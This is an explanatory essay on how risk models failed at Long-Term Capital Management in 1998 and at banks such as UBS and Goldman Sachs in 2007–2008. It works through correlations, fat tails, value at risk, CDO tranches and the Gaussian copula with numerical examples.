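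Correlations matter so much because a fund like LTCM relies on losses in some positions coinciding with gains in others. Suppose a portfolio consists of N equal positions, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. Each position makes up 1/N of the portfolio, so Markowitz's formula gives

Var = N × σ²/N² + N(N − 1) × ρσ²/N² = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For 20 positions, the results are as follows.

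| Correlation | Variance of the portfolio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050σ² | 0.22σ |
| 0.1 | 0.145σ² | 0.38σ |
| 0.3 | 0.335σ² | 0.58σ |
| 0.7 | 0.715σ² | 0.85σ |

If the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the standard deviation rises about 2.2-fold, even though no single position becomes more volatile. Adding positions helps little, because the variance never falls below ρσ² however large N is. LTCM's margin covered part of such a rise, since going from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the standard deviation by less than 1.5. The real portfolio was more complicated than this example. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the example's standard deviation 1.5 times as large, but all of LTCM's margins together made its modelled volatility only 1.3 times the realised figure.

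### August and September 1998

LTCM's trouble began before the crisis, when Salomon Brothers, recently bought by a new owner, announced on 7 July 1998 that it would close its American arbitrage desk. The desk had lost about $200 million that year and held many of the same positions as LTCM. Salomon assigned the positions to staff who were not accountable for losses from selling them, so they sold fast, and prices moved against everyone else with similar trades.

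On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued the currency. American shares rose that day, and LTCM had little invested in Russia. But banks and funds that had lost money there started selling other holdings to raise cash, and investors rushed into the safest and most easily traded assets. LTCM had mostly sold such assets short and bought ones that were riskier or harder to trade.

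On 21 August Long-Term Capital Management lost $550 million as swap spreads widened in the United States and Britain and a merger it had bet on fell through. A partner told MacKenzie that correlations between the fund's positions jumped to around 0.7. Royal Dutch's premium over Shell more than doubled and at times exceeded 17 per cent. The fund lost 44 per cent of its capital in August, leaving $2.3 billion by Feridun's account.

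LTCM was still not bankrupt, and it was using only about half of its available money to finance its positions. On 2 September Meriwether faxed investors an estimate of the loss and invited them to put in more capital, since wider price gaps meant larger profits if the gaps closed. The fax was on the internet within minutes. That day the price of hurricane bonds, which insurers use to pass on storm risk, fell by 20 per cent. The risk of hurricanes had not changed, but traders knew that LTCM held some of the bonds.

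Under LTCM's contracts, whichever side had lost money on a trade gave the other collateral, in an amount that depended on current market prices. Almost nobody was trading, so many different prices were defensible. Banks that feared LTCM would fail chose prices that made its losses look large, because they would keep the collateral if the fund failed. LTCM could ask three outside dealers to settle a dispute, but they also expected it to fail. This pricing cost the fund about $1 billion on its index options alone, nearly half of its September losses.

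When officials from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York met LTCM on 20 September, the fund could no longer avoid bankruptcy without outside help. The New York Fed brought LTCM's largest creditors together, and fourteen banks put in $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund. The previous owners kept $400 million, about a tenth of what their holdings had recently been worth. The banks finished selling the portfolio in December 1999.

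### The August loss in standard deviations

Feridun reports that LTCM aimed for a daily standard deviation of $45 million. This is plausible because, if daily returns are independent, it implies an annual standard deviation of 45 × √252 = $714 million, or 18 per cent of $4 billion. That is between the 14.5 per cent in the fund's model and the 20 per cent it told investors to expect. The loss on 21 August was 12 times the daily target.

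The fund's target daily standard deviation of $45 million implies a standard deviation of $45 million × √21 = $206 million for a month of 21 trading days. It had $2.3 billion left after losing 44 per cent in August, so it must have started the month with about $4.1 billion and lost about $1.8 billion, or 8.8 standard deviations. The fund's other volatility figures give different numbers of standard deviations.

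| Measure of volatility | One month's standard deviation | August loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Realised, 11% a year | 3.2% | 13.9 |
| Modelled, 14.5% a year | 4.2% | 10.5 |
| Daily target of $45 million | $206 million | 8.8 |
| Told to investors, 20% a year | 5.8% | 7.6 |

Even on the most forgiving measure, a normal distribution would produce such a month about once in 80 trillion.

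The Independent quoted Michael Mussa, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, as saying that the market movements were ten standard deviations out and that, according to models, such an event should happen once in a thousand years. These descriptions are inconsistent under a normal distribution, where the worst monthly fall in a thousand years should be only about 3.8 standard deviations. If monthly returns instead follow Student's t-distribution, a fall of ten standard deviations happens about once in 400 years with three degrees of freedom and once in 1,150 years with four.

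The rise in correlations does not fully explain the loss. If correlations in the portfolio of 20 positions had risen from 0.3 to 0.7 and nothing else had changed, LTCM's modelled volatility would have risen from 14.5 to about 21 per cent a year, and the August fall would still have been more than seven standard deviations. The positions also moved much further than expected. The average American swap spread rose by 23 basis points between June–July and September. The model's standard deviation of 15 basis points a year is equivalent to 6.8 basis points over those two and a half months, so the spread moved by about 3.4 standard deviations.

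A fund can survive one such move. But if all 20 positions lose 3.4 of their own standard deviations at once, the portfolio loses 3.4σ. Its modelled standard deviation is only 0.58σ, so this is a fall of almost six standard deviations.

### How much capital the fund needed

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, asked how much capital the fund needed to support its risks. One can express the answer as a multiple of the standard deviation over the period in question. The multiple depends on how small a chance of losing everything the fund will accept and on the shape of the distribution. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and a mean of zero, the chance of losing more than k standard deviations is

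P = (1/π) × (arctan(1/k) − k/(k² + 1))

The table gives the multiples for this distribution, the version with four degrees of freedom, and the normal distribution. All three have the same standard deviation.

| Accepted chance of a larger loss | Normal | Student's t, 4 degrees | Student's t, 3 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.62 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 5.07 | 5.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 9.22 | 12.82 |

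These probabilities are one-sided, meaning they count only losses. Statistical tables often list two-sided probabilities, which also count large gains, and the two are easy to confuse. The two-sided multiple for 1 in 100 is 2.58 for the normal distribution and 3.26 for the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. Someone who compared the one-sided normal multiple of 2.33 with the two-sided t multiple of 3.26 would conclude that the fat tail requires 40 per cent more capital at that level, when the correct figure is 14 per cent. Fat tails make a large difference only at much smaller probabilities.

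Feridun notes that risk should be measured over the time the fund would need to raise new money, which may be long after heavy losses. The fund's $4 billion of capital was 5.6 times its annual standard deviation of $714 million. The chance of losing it all in a year would then be 1 in 93 million under a normal distribution, about 1 in 1,450 under a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, and 1 in 860 under one with three.

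Replacing the normal distribution with a fat-tailed one makes ruin far more likely, but a fund with a 1 in 860 chance of ruin each year would still be very unlucky to fail in its fifth year. (We hear about LTCM because it failed, and with hundreds of funds in business, it is less surprising that one of them was so unlucky.) The size of the standard deviation also matters, and Feridun thinks LTCM's could easily double in turbulent times. At $1.43 billion a year, the same capital is only 2.8 standard deviations, and the chance of ruin rises to 1 in 120 for three degrees of freedom and 1 in 390 even for a normal distribution.

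### One matrix for two jobs

Jorion concluded that LTCM had severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets. He also criticised it for using one covariance matrix both to choose its positions and to measure their risk. If an error in the matrix makes a position look safer than it is, the fund is more likely to take that position, and its risk managers are less likely to notice the danger because they rely on the same matrix.

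The effect is easy to see in trades with two legs. If two bonds each have a standard deviation of 10 per cent and their correlation is ρ, buying one and selling the other leaves a standard deviation of

10 × √(2(1 − ρ)) per cent

This is 2.8 per cent at a correlation of 0.96 but only 1.4 per cent at 0.99, so small errors in estimating a high correlation matter a great deal.

Suppose a fund has 60 months of normally distributed returns on 20 separate pairs of bonds, and the true correlation is 0.96 for every pair. By chance, the highest measured correlation among the 20 will typically be about 0.975, which gives a standard deviation of 2.2 per cent instead of 2.8. If the fund picks that pair and estimates its risk from the same data, it will underestimate the risk by a little over a fifth. Using other data to estimate the risk would avoid this error, but both sets of data could still come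 from calm years.

Jorion also thought that optimising in this way led the fund towards trades that looked like arbitrage in recent data but were bets that nothing extreme would happen. Feridun agrees, and says LTCM maximised its expected return while keeping its estimated risk at the level of the American market. He argues that it was making much the same bet on credit spreads in most countries, and thinks it relied too much on value at risk and did too little stress testing.

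MacKenzie's interviews give good reason to doubt parts of this. The traders had often built the models themselves and knew their flaws, and Meriwether would not make a trade until he thought he understood why the price gap existed. Raising the swap spread's standard deviation by a quarter, from 12 to 15 basis points, would have just about corrected the error in the example with 20 pairs. The fund's realised volatility also stayed below the modelled figure, but this is weaker evidence because the years before August 1998 contained no month like it.

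The stress tests dealt with specific disasters. The partners expected that investors would flee to safe assets in a crisis and that this would hurt the fund. But they assumed that other arbitrageurs would then buy the cheap assets and stop the price gaps from widening much further.

### The same trades in many hands

MacKenzie argues that this assumption failed because the other arbitrageurs already held the same positions. LTCM's profits had attracted imitators among banks and hedge funds. LTCM tried to keep its trades secret, for example by using different banks for the two legs of a trade, but a trader who saw one leg could often guess the other. Some trades, such as Royal Dutch against Shell, were well known before LTCM existed. By the summer of 1998, other firms collectively held positions that matched much of LTCM's portfolio.

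A fall in prices can then cause further falls. A fund with leverage L that loses an amount d must sell positions worth (L − 1)d to return to its original leverage. At a leverage of 27, a fund that loses $100 million must sell $2.6 billion of its positions. These sales push prices down, so other investors with the same positions lose money and have to sell as well. Schinasi and Smith, in *Portfolio Diversification, Leverage, and Financial Contagion*, show that an investor with borrowed money may find it best to reduce all risky holdings after a loss on just one of them, even if no lender demands repayment. Shocks can therefore spread between otherwise unrelated markets through the investors they share.

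To test his explanation, MacKenzie looked for cases, such as swap spreads, in which selling by arbitrageurs and a flight to safety would have had different effects. Frightened investors buying government bonds would have widened swap spreads everywhere, whereas arbitrageurs closing positions would have widened them most where LTCM and its imitators had bet on narrowing, and least where they had bet on widening.

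| Country | LTCM's position | Average spread, June–July | Average spread, September | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | gained if the spread narrowed | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| United States | gained if the spread narrowed | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Japan | neutral | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | gained if the spread widened | 17 | 23 | 6 |

The spreads are in basis points. They fit the pattern, though the contrast is smaller in relative terms, since the French spread rose by about a third and the American by a little over half.

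American mortgage securities provide sharper evidence. The yield gap on top-rated commercial mortgage bonds, which LTCM held, widened by 23 basis points, while the gap on lower-rated corporate bonds widened by only 3. Investors worried about default would have avoided the corporate bonds more. MacKenzie found data on nine of LTCM's thirteen main positions, and all nine were consistent with selling by arbitrageurs. A flight to safety could not explain five of them and may not explain the other four.

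He also compares 1998 with September 2001, when the attacks on the United States caused another flight to safety. Meriwether's next fund, JWM Partners, held broadly similar but much smaller positions, and other firms had perhaps a tenth as much money in such trades as in 1998. The fund's return that month was about zero.

The price data came from JWM Partners, and many of the people MacKenzie interviewed had an interest in blaming imitators rather than LTCM. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held. It is also impossible to tell from the price patterns whether the selling came from imitators or from traders who expected LTCM to collapse and wanted to get out first. But both explanations depend on many people sharing or knowing about the same positions, so this uncertainty does not weaken the case for crowding.

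Some commentators think value at risk made the selling worse. When prices become more volatile, a bank's estimated value at risk rises, and if it exceeds a limit the bank has set, its traders may have to sell. One trader told MacKenzie that the accountants in charge of some investment banks would say, "you've hit your risk limit. Close the position."

Jorion (2007), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, points out that limits can cause joint selling only if banks start with similar positions. He cites Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien, who studied six American commercial banks from January 1998 to March 2000 and found an average correlation of only 0.17 between their daily trading revenues, though it was twice as high when measured over five-day periods. The same banks mostly overestimated their value at risk, and the capital that regulators required against trading losses was only about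 2 per cent of the total, so regulation probably did not force them to sell. The study did not cover hedge funds or independent investment banks, where much of the crowding seems to have been.

### A loss of 1.4 per cent

Lleo and Ziemba value LTCM's positions in 1998 at $129 billion, so a loss of $1.8 billion was 1.4 per cent of their value. An investor who had bought the same positions without borrowing would have had a poor month and could have waited for prices to recover. The premium of Royal Dutch over Shell eventually disappeared in the spring of 2001.

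Lleo and Ziemba blame the failure on overbetting, and explain the idea with a simple gamble. A player wins $2 for each dollar staked with a probability of 0.4 and loses the dollar otherwise, so the expected gain is 20 cents per dollar. If he stakes a fraction f of his wealth every time, the long-run growth rate per bet is

g(f) = 0.4 ln(1 + 2f) + 0.6 ln(1 − f)

In one example, a gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run, by about 1 per cent a bet, when he stakes 10 per cent of it each time. If he stakes 20 per cent, growth is close to zero, and if he stakes more than that, he is almost certain to lose nearly everything in the long run, although every bet is in his favour. LTCM's trades may likewise have been good ones that it made too large.

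Leverage does not explain why prices moved as they did, and MacKenzie compares blaming it for the collapse to blaming a plane crash on the plane having left the ground. But LTCM chose how much leverage to use. In August 1997 its assets were 19 times its capital, and returning $2.7 billion to investors while keeping similar positions helped push the ratio to around 30. If the fund had kept that money, its loss in August 1998 would have been 27 per cent of its capital instead of 44. It would also have had about $2 billion left after the $4.6 billion in total losses that Lleo and Ziemba estimate. They doubt that LTCM would have held the money in reserve, though, and suspect it might have made even riskier bets.

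*Corporate Risk Management* (Dionne, 2019) faults LTCM's lenders as well as its managers. LTCM's investors could not withdraw their money for three years, but the banks on the other side of its trades could demand collateral every day. A trade that was certain to make money by the time it matured could therefore still ruin the fund before then. The volatility that LTCM measured reflected little of this danger, because the banks had never before had reason to value its positions at the worst plausible price.

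Crowding may have made the fund look safer while the danger grew. As more arbitrageurs bought what LTCM had bought, price gaps probably closed faster, which brought LTCM's profits in sooner and may have reduced its measured volatility. The observed correlations of 0.1 came from years when arbitrageurs were mostly adding to these trades, so they were very weak evidence of what would happen once many of the same firms had to sell.

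## What bank risk models missed in 2007 and 2008

In August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily within a few days. Khandani and Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* cites press reports of month-to-date losses between 5 and 30 per cent at some of the most consistently profitable of these funds. One such fund, run by Goldman Sachs, had lost 27 per cent since January. David Viniar, Goldman's finance chief, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

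### Twenty-five standard deviations

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare a 25-sigma loss would be if daily losses were normally distributed, assuming 250 trading days a year.

| Loss on one day | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 3 years |
| 5 sigma | 14,000 years |
| 7 sigma | 3.1 billion years |
| 10 sigma | 5 × 10²⁰ years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

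One commentator joked that Goldman's models predicted such events only once in 100,000 years. Under a normal distribution, a loss of about 5.4 standard deviations occurs that often.

The sensible conclusion is that the model was wrong. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the argument with Bayes' rule, in reply to partners of Long-Term Capital Management who had called their own losses a "10 sigma" event. If N is the hypothesis that losses are normal, F the hypothesis that they have a fat tail, and E the event, then

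P(N | E) / P(F | E) = [P(E | N) / P(E | F)] × [P(N) / P(F)]

Suppose someone initially thinks the normal distribution is a million times more likely to be correct than Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. A 25-sigma loss is about 4 × 10¹³² times more probable under the t-distribution, so after one day with such a loss, they should favour the t-distribution by more than 10¹²⁶ to one.

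Fat tails can make a 25-sigma loss far more likely than Dowd and colleagues allowed. Under the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, such a loss happens about once in 295 years. They dismissed the objection that real losses have fat tails, writing that moving the decimal point a hundred places makes no practical difference to a probability so small.

Viniar, however, spoke of several days in a row. If days are independent, even this t-distribution produces two consecutive 25-sigma losses only once in about 22 million years. An error in the model's standard deviation is a far more likely explanation. If the true standard deviation that week was ten times the model's, each move was only 2.5 sigma, and a normal distribution produces a loss at least that large about once in 161 days.

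Salmon (2007), in *One Question for David Viniar*, objected that markets were volatile but not that volatile. Goldman's explanation, reprinted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007), was that investors were reducing their leverage in a market with few buyers, and that there had been no important news about the companies whose shares it held. So the violent movements were probably in the combinations of shares that these funds owned. A standard deviation calculated from years when similar funds were expanding was a poor guide to what would happen when they all sold, as had also been true in 1998.

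Goldman repeated the mistake in January 2015, when the Swiss National Bank stopped holding down the value of the franc. Harvey Schwartz, Viniar's successor, called the franc's jump "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move". Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements* traces his figure to the franc's volatility of around 2 per cent during the three years of the peg, and notes that the currency had been far more volatile before. If that 2 per cent is an annual figure, as volatilities usually are, a jump of 30 per cent in one day is about 240 daily standard deviations. But the peg had kept volatility low, so the 2 per cent figure was almost useless for predicting how the franc would move without the peg.

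Kay (2015), in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models*, compares betting against the franc to tailgating. Nobody can predict which day the driver will crash, but a crash becomes very likely over time. He argues that extreme outcomes come much more often from events a model leaves out than from events to which it assigns tiny probabilities.

### Two kinds of value at risk

Banks calculated value at risk (VaR) in different ways. The variance-based method multiplies the standard deviation of returns by a fixed number, which is 2.33 for a 99 per cent VaR if returns are normally distributed.

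Historical simulation estimates potential losses from past market moves, without needing a variance or a normal distribution. The bank takes the positions it holds today and calculates what they would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 250 trading days. It sorts the 250 results and finds the loss that only 1 per cent of them exceed, which lies between the second and third worst. The result reflects any fat tails or simultaneous falls in the record, but the method cannot produce a loss larger than the worst in that record.

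Large banks used both methods, and historical simulation was common. *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) describes a one-year window as typical for historical simulation. A short, calm record can make either method underestimate risk. Assuming normally distributed returns can't explain why a bank's historical simulation failed, because that method doesn't make the assumption.

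Jorion estimates that the daily volatility of the S&P 500 averaged only 0.7 per cent from 2004 to 2006. If returns are normally distributed and their volatility doubles, a loss that used to be exceeded on 1 per cent of days is exceeded on 12 per cent. A bank that had not updated its 99 per cent VaR would then have losses above it on about 31 days in 250, instead of two or three.

A one-year window adjusts slowly. After 20 days of doubled volatility, it still contains 230 calm days, and the standard deviation calculated from it has risen by only about 11 per cent. Losses should then exceed the variance-based VaR on nearly 10 per cent of days. Jorion compares this method with one that gives recent days more weight:

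σₜ² = 0.94σₜ₋₁² + 0.06rₜ₋₁²

where σₜ² is the variance estimated for day t and rₜ₋₁ is the previous day's return. After the same 20 days, this estimate of sigma has typically risen by 77 per cent, and losses exceed VaR on about 2 per cent of days. Faster updating thus repairs much of the damage when volatility rises gradually. It does nothing about the first bad day, and it has a cost in calm markets, because it also lowers VaR faster and may encourage larger positions.

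### How often losses exceeded the forecast

Banks test their VaR by counting exceptions, the days when they lose more than the forecast. A bank should have two or three a year at the 99 per cent level and about 13 at the 95 per cent level. Jorion collected the counts that five banks reported.

| Bank and VaR level | Expected per year | 2006 | 2007 | Second half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 95% | 13 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
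| Bear Stearns, 95% | 13 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| JPMorgan Chase, 99% | 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Credit Suisse, 99% | 3 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| UBS, 99% | 3 | 0 | 29 | 29 |

(The last column covers the third and fourth quarters of each bank's financial year. Jorion's quarterly figures for Bear Stearns add up to 28, one more than his total.)

UBS's daily losses exceeded its VaR 29 times in one year. If the VaR had been correct and the daily results independent, the chance of 29 or more such losses in a year would have been about 1 in 10²¹. Jorion concludes that the bank's system was certainly flawed. All 29 losses came in the second half of the year, when they fell on almost a quarter of trading days. If returns were normally distributed, losses would exceed VaR that often only if the true standard deviation were about three times the one used in the forecast.

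Goldman had fewer exceptions than expected in the same year. This does not contradict Viniar, because the count covers the bank's own trading and he was talking about funds that Goldman managed. The bank's VaR could pass its test even when the standard deviation of one of those funds was useless.

In 2006, the five banks together should have had about 35 exceptions but had five, so anyone who tested their models at the end of that year would have found them too cautious, if anything. These tests also count how often losses exceed VaR without measuring by how much, so 29 small exceptions and 29 enormous ones give the same result.

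### Safe bonds made from risky mortgages

The largest losses at UBS came from bonds whose prices had hardly moved. These were the top tranches, or layers, of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool other bonds and divide the income and losses among investors. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest takes losses only after the tranches below it have been wiped out. Banks called the highest tranche super senior. It had the top credit rating, AAA, and paid very little interest because investors considered it almost free of risk.

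Many CDOs held middle-ranking bonds from earlier pools of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. An invented example shows how suddenly the super senior tranche of such a CDO can fail. Suppose each bond absorbs losses between 4 and 6 per cent of its mortgage pool, and the super senior tranche absorbs losses above 40 per cent of the CDO. If every mortgage pool does equally badly, the results are as follows.

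| Loss on the mortgages | Loss on the bonds in the CDO | Loss on the super senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 4.8% | 40% | 0 |
| 5.0% | 50% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 75% | 58% |
| 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The super senior investor loses nothing until mortgage losses exceed 4.8 per cent, but he loses his whole investment if they reach 6 per cent. As long as mortgage losses stay well below 4.8 per cent, his income is steady and its measured variance is close to zero.

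Jorion compares owning a super senior tranche to selling a put option with a strike price far below the current market price. While American house prices rose, few borrowers defaulted, and the tranches showed no price volatility. A longer record would have helped only if it had included a large national fall in house prices and someone had worked out how that fall would affect the tranche. The tranche's price history alone contained no useful information about that effect, whether a bank used it to calculate a variance or a quantile.

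Lenders also tightened their terms abruptly. *The Turner Review*, which Adair Turner wrote in 2009 as chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, reproduces IMF estimates of the haircuts that lenders required. The typical haircut on AAA tranches of CDOs made from asset-backed securities rose from 2–4 per cent in April 2007 to 95 per cent by August 2008, and even the later figure was theoretical because lenders no longer accepted these CDOs as collateral. An investor can hold about 33 times his own money in such bonds at a 3 per cent haircut, but barely more than his own money at 95 per cent.

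### How $50 billion disappeared from UBS's reports

UBS published an account of its losses for shareholders in April 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission then checked the underlying inquiry and confirmed its main conclusions. According to the commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, including $21.7 billion on super senior tranches. The bank had held $50 billion of these tranches just before the crisis, so the write-downs on them equalled about 43 per cent of that holding.

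UBS's investment bank built CDOs and sold most of the tranches to investors. The super senior tranches paid too little to attract many buyers, so UBS kept them and bought some from other banks too. It then hedged many of these positions.

In some trades, a specialist insurer promised to cover losses on an individual tranche. In others, which UBS called AMPS trades, the bank bought protection against only the first 2–4 per cent of losses on a larger portfolio. UBS treated positions with either kind of hedge as fully protected, so they became "VaR neutral" and disappeared from the reports to senior managers, which showed only net positions.

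AMPS trades protected against a 4 per cent loss, so even if they had covered the entire $50 billion, they would have paid out at most $2 billion. That protection may have looked generous for a bond whose price had barely moved. The insurers' promises were weak because an insurer that has guaranteed many CDOs is most likely to fail when CDOs do badly, which is when a bank needs the protection. UBS did not take this link into account.

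Jorion, citing UBS's shareholder report, explains that for the AAA tranches it did include in its VaR calculation, the bank used the yields on ordinary AAA corporate bonds. Those bonds usually lose value gradually as the company weakens, whereas a super senior tranche can lose nearly all its value once losses have wiped out the tranches below it. Even a perfect VaR formula would have given the wrong answer, because the price history came from a different kind of asset.

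UBS's other risk measures failed too. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank based its VaR and stress tests on data from five years of "relatively positive growth". The Banking Commission adds that UBS rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The bank's traders also believed they could sell the $50 billion of tranches at short notice.

Some people inside UBS saw trouble coming in the mortgage market. Its research analysts gave investors a presentation titled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", though they did not expect AAA bonds to suffer. In May 2007, managers in the bond business drafted a plan for more securitisation that would have required much higher VaR limits. For most business lines, UBS had no limit on the face value of the tranches, however safe they looked. Such a limit would have been crude, but it would have forced somebody to notice them.

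### The Gaussian copula and simultaneous defaults

The AAA ratings rested on models of how often borrowers or bonds default together. Jorion describes the usual procedure, in which an analyst simulates the value of each asset in a pool and counts a default when that value falls below a cut-off. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of losses for the pool. The analyst then makes the lower tranches just thick enough to bring the top tranche's default probability down to the level a AAA rating requires.

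A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how several quantities move together, separately from how each behaves alone. The Gaussian copula, which David X. Li applied to defaults in 2000, borrows this part from the normal distribution. In its simplest version, bond i has a financial strength of

Xᵢ = √ρ M + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ

where M is a condition that all the bonds share, such as the state of the housing market, and Zᵢ is the bond's own luck. M and every Zᵢ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The correlation between any two strengths is ρ, and a bond defaults if its strength falls below a threshold chosen to match its own default probability.

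This model has no tail dependence when ρ is below 1. Suppose bond 1 has an extremely bad strength of −x. Given this, the strength of bond 2 is normal with a mean of −ρx and a variance of 1 − ρ². The chance that bond 2 does even worse is

P(X₂ < −x | X₁ = −x) = Φ(−x√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where Φ gives the probability below a point under the standard normal distribution. As x grows, this chance falls to zero. The coefficient of tail dependence is the limiting chance that one bond is in its worst share q of outcomes if the other is in its own worst share q, as q shrinks towards zero. It equals twice the limit of the expression above, so it is zero as well.

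With a correlation of 0.5, the conditional chance falls as follows.

| Worst share of outcomes | Chance that bond 2 is in its worst share if bond 1 is |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.01% | 2.3% |

A copula built from Student's t-distribution divides all the strengths by the same random number. Occasionally that number is close to zero, which makes all the strengths extreme together. With three degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the chance approaches 31 per cent instead of zero.

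A CDO investor cares less about this limit than about the chance that a large part of the pool defaults. Suppose a CDO holds a very large number of similar bonds, each with a 5 per cent chance of defaulting and losing all its value. The super senior tranche loses money if more than 40 per cent of the bonds default. The two copulas give these probabilities of such a loss.

| Correlation | Gaussian copula | t copula, 3 degrees of freedom |
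|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 113 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 225 | 1 in 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 29 |

At a low correlation, changing the copula makes the tranche about 2,000 times more dangerous. But raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 while keeping the Gaussian copula makes it almost 1,000 times more dangerous. An analyst who kept the Gaussian copula could therefore still have warned investors by using a higher correlation.

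Jorion blames the correlation estimates. The rating agencies made them in a period of rising house prices, when few borrowers defaulted together. The estimates were therefore too low, which made AAA tranches with thin layers of protection look safe. The formula made the error worse because it turned a low correlation into an extremely small chance of disaster. With the t copula and the same correlation of 0.1, the tranche in the example would have looked far too risky for a AAA rating.

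### Ratings, cheap funding and pay

Perhaps the choice of formula mattered little because banks had strong reasons not to look for danger. Jorion cites Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who argued that large banks did not run meaningful stress tests because they expected governments to rescue them. Jorion also cites Gunter Löffler's finding that standard statistical models of American house prices would have produced a range of forecasts that included the actual fall, which suggests that banks could have foreseen a fall of that size.

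UBS's internal funding terms made super senior tranches attractive to its traders. The bank's high credit rating let it borrow cheaply, and it lent to its own trading businesses on the same favourable terms whatever they bought. A trader could use this money to buy a tranche, pay a little for a hedge and book the remaining interest as profit. Because the margin was small, the trader needed a large position to make a substantial profit. At a margin of 0.2 per cent a year, for example, a $50 billion position would earn $100 million a year, and the bank would need 217 years of such profits to make up for the $21.7 billion it wrote down.

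*UBS report lists failures in risk management* adds that the bank's pay rewarded short-term profits over avoiding risk in the long term. But the Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn larger bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. It pointed out that UBS kept adding super senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that the people responsible believed the tranches were safe.

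Both accounts can be true. A bonus for this year's profit makes a steady trade attractive even to someone who honestly thinks it is safe, and it gives him no reason to spend months looking for a flaw. The Commission examined what people knew and intended, but it did not measure how different pay would have changed what they bought.

Ratings had a more direct influence. In late 2002 or early 2003, UBS's credit controllers downgraded Japan, so the unit that managed the bank's cash reserves had to cut its holdings of Japanese government bonds. According to the shareholder report that Varma quotes in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, the unit then started to buy American asset-backed securities and held about $30 billion of them by June 2007. UBS later wrote down $1.99 billion on its liquidity reserves, the money that was supposed to be available in an emergency.

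For UBS, the ratings, the netting of hedged positions and the cheap funding seem to have mattered more than whether its VaR assumed a normal distribution. The effect of the Gaussian copula is harder to separate from that of the ratings, because models based on it helped produce them.

The contrast with Goldman Sachs also supports the view that using a model well matters more than its formula. In December 2006, Goldman noticed that its mortgage desk had lost more than its VaR for several days in a row, investigated, and reduced its positions. Jorion, who takes the story from a newspaper article, thinks this explains why Goldman avoided the worst of what followed. The losses were a useful warning because the market prices of the desk's positions moved. UBS's hedged tranches could not have triggered such a warning while the bank treated them as VaR neutral.

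### Two diagnoses from 2009

*The Turner Review* lists four problems with value at risk (VaR), including that many banks estimated it from short periods, often 12 months. Calm markets therefore lowered the estimate and encouraged banks to take larger positions. Even ten years of data would probably not have revealed the scale of the danger, according to the review. Many models also assumed normal distributions.

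Turner's third criticism is that the models assume one bank's trades don't affect the market and other banks act independently. If many banks hold similar positions, as arbitrageurs did in 1998, measured risk can be lowest when the system is most fragile. Turner noted that VaR had indicated low risk in the spring of 2007.

His last criticism was of the usual statistical assumption that past observations are a random sample from a fixed set of possibilities. He doubted that this assumption applies to economic and social relationships at all. If it doesn't, longer records and better formulas can help only up to a point. He recommended stress tests that include how other banks would react, with regulators choosing some of the scenarios. He also accepted that, in extreme circumstances, government support may be the only defence.

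RiskMetrics Group (2009) replied that some of these reasons for rejecting VaR were wrong and that short-term risk measures could still contribute to capital rules. The company sold VaR models, so it had a commercial interest in defending them. But a measure of tomorrow's likely losses can be useful to a trading desk even if it's a poor guide to the capital a bank needs to survive a crisis.

Jorion was more hopeful than Turner that the models could be repaired. He argued that a big loss does not prove that a model failed. The S&P 500 lost 38 per cent in 2008, so a portfolio with half the market's exposure should have lost about 19 per cent. American shares had fallen even further in 1931, by 43 per cent. If a manager knew this history and accepted the exposure, the loss was due to bad luck rather than a bad model.

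One explanation for the failures in 2007 is that the models used volatilities from quiet periods, low correlations and unsuitable substitutes for missing prices, all problems that risk managers knew about in principle. Many banks also assumed that a corporate bond and the insurance against its default would always move together. The gap between them widened sharply in 2008, and supposedly hedged positions lost a lot of money.

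He thought the main problems after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 were ones that most scenarios had left out. Regulators suddenly restricted short selling, which ruined many hedges. To understand the effects of Lehman's failure, a bank would have needed to know who had lent to whom across the financial system.

Jorion also criticised banks for false precision. At the end of 2007, Deutsche Bank reported that it needed 13,611 million euros in capital for a 99.98 per cent chance of surviving the coming year, or a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing. He thought the true figure was uncertain by several billion. The insurer AIG claimed that its capital of $108 billion was $15 billion more than it needed, and then required a rescue of $170 billion.

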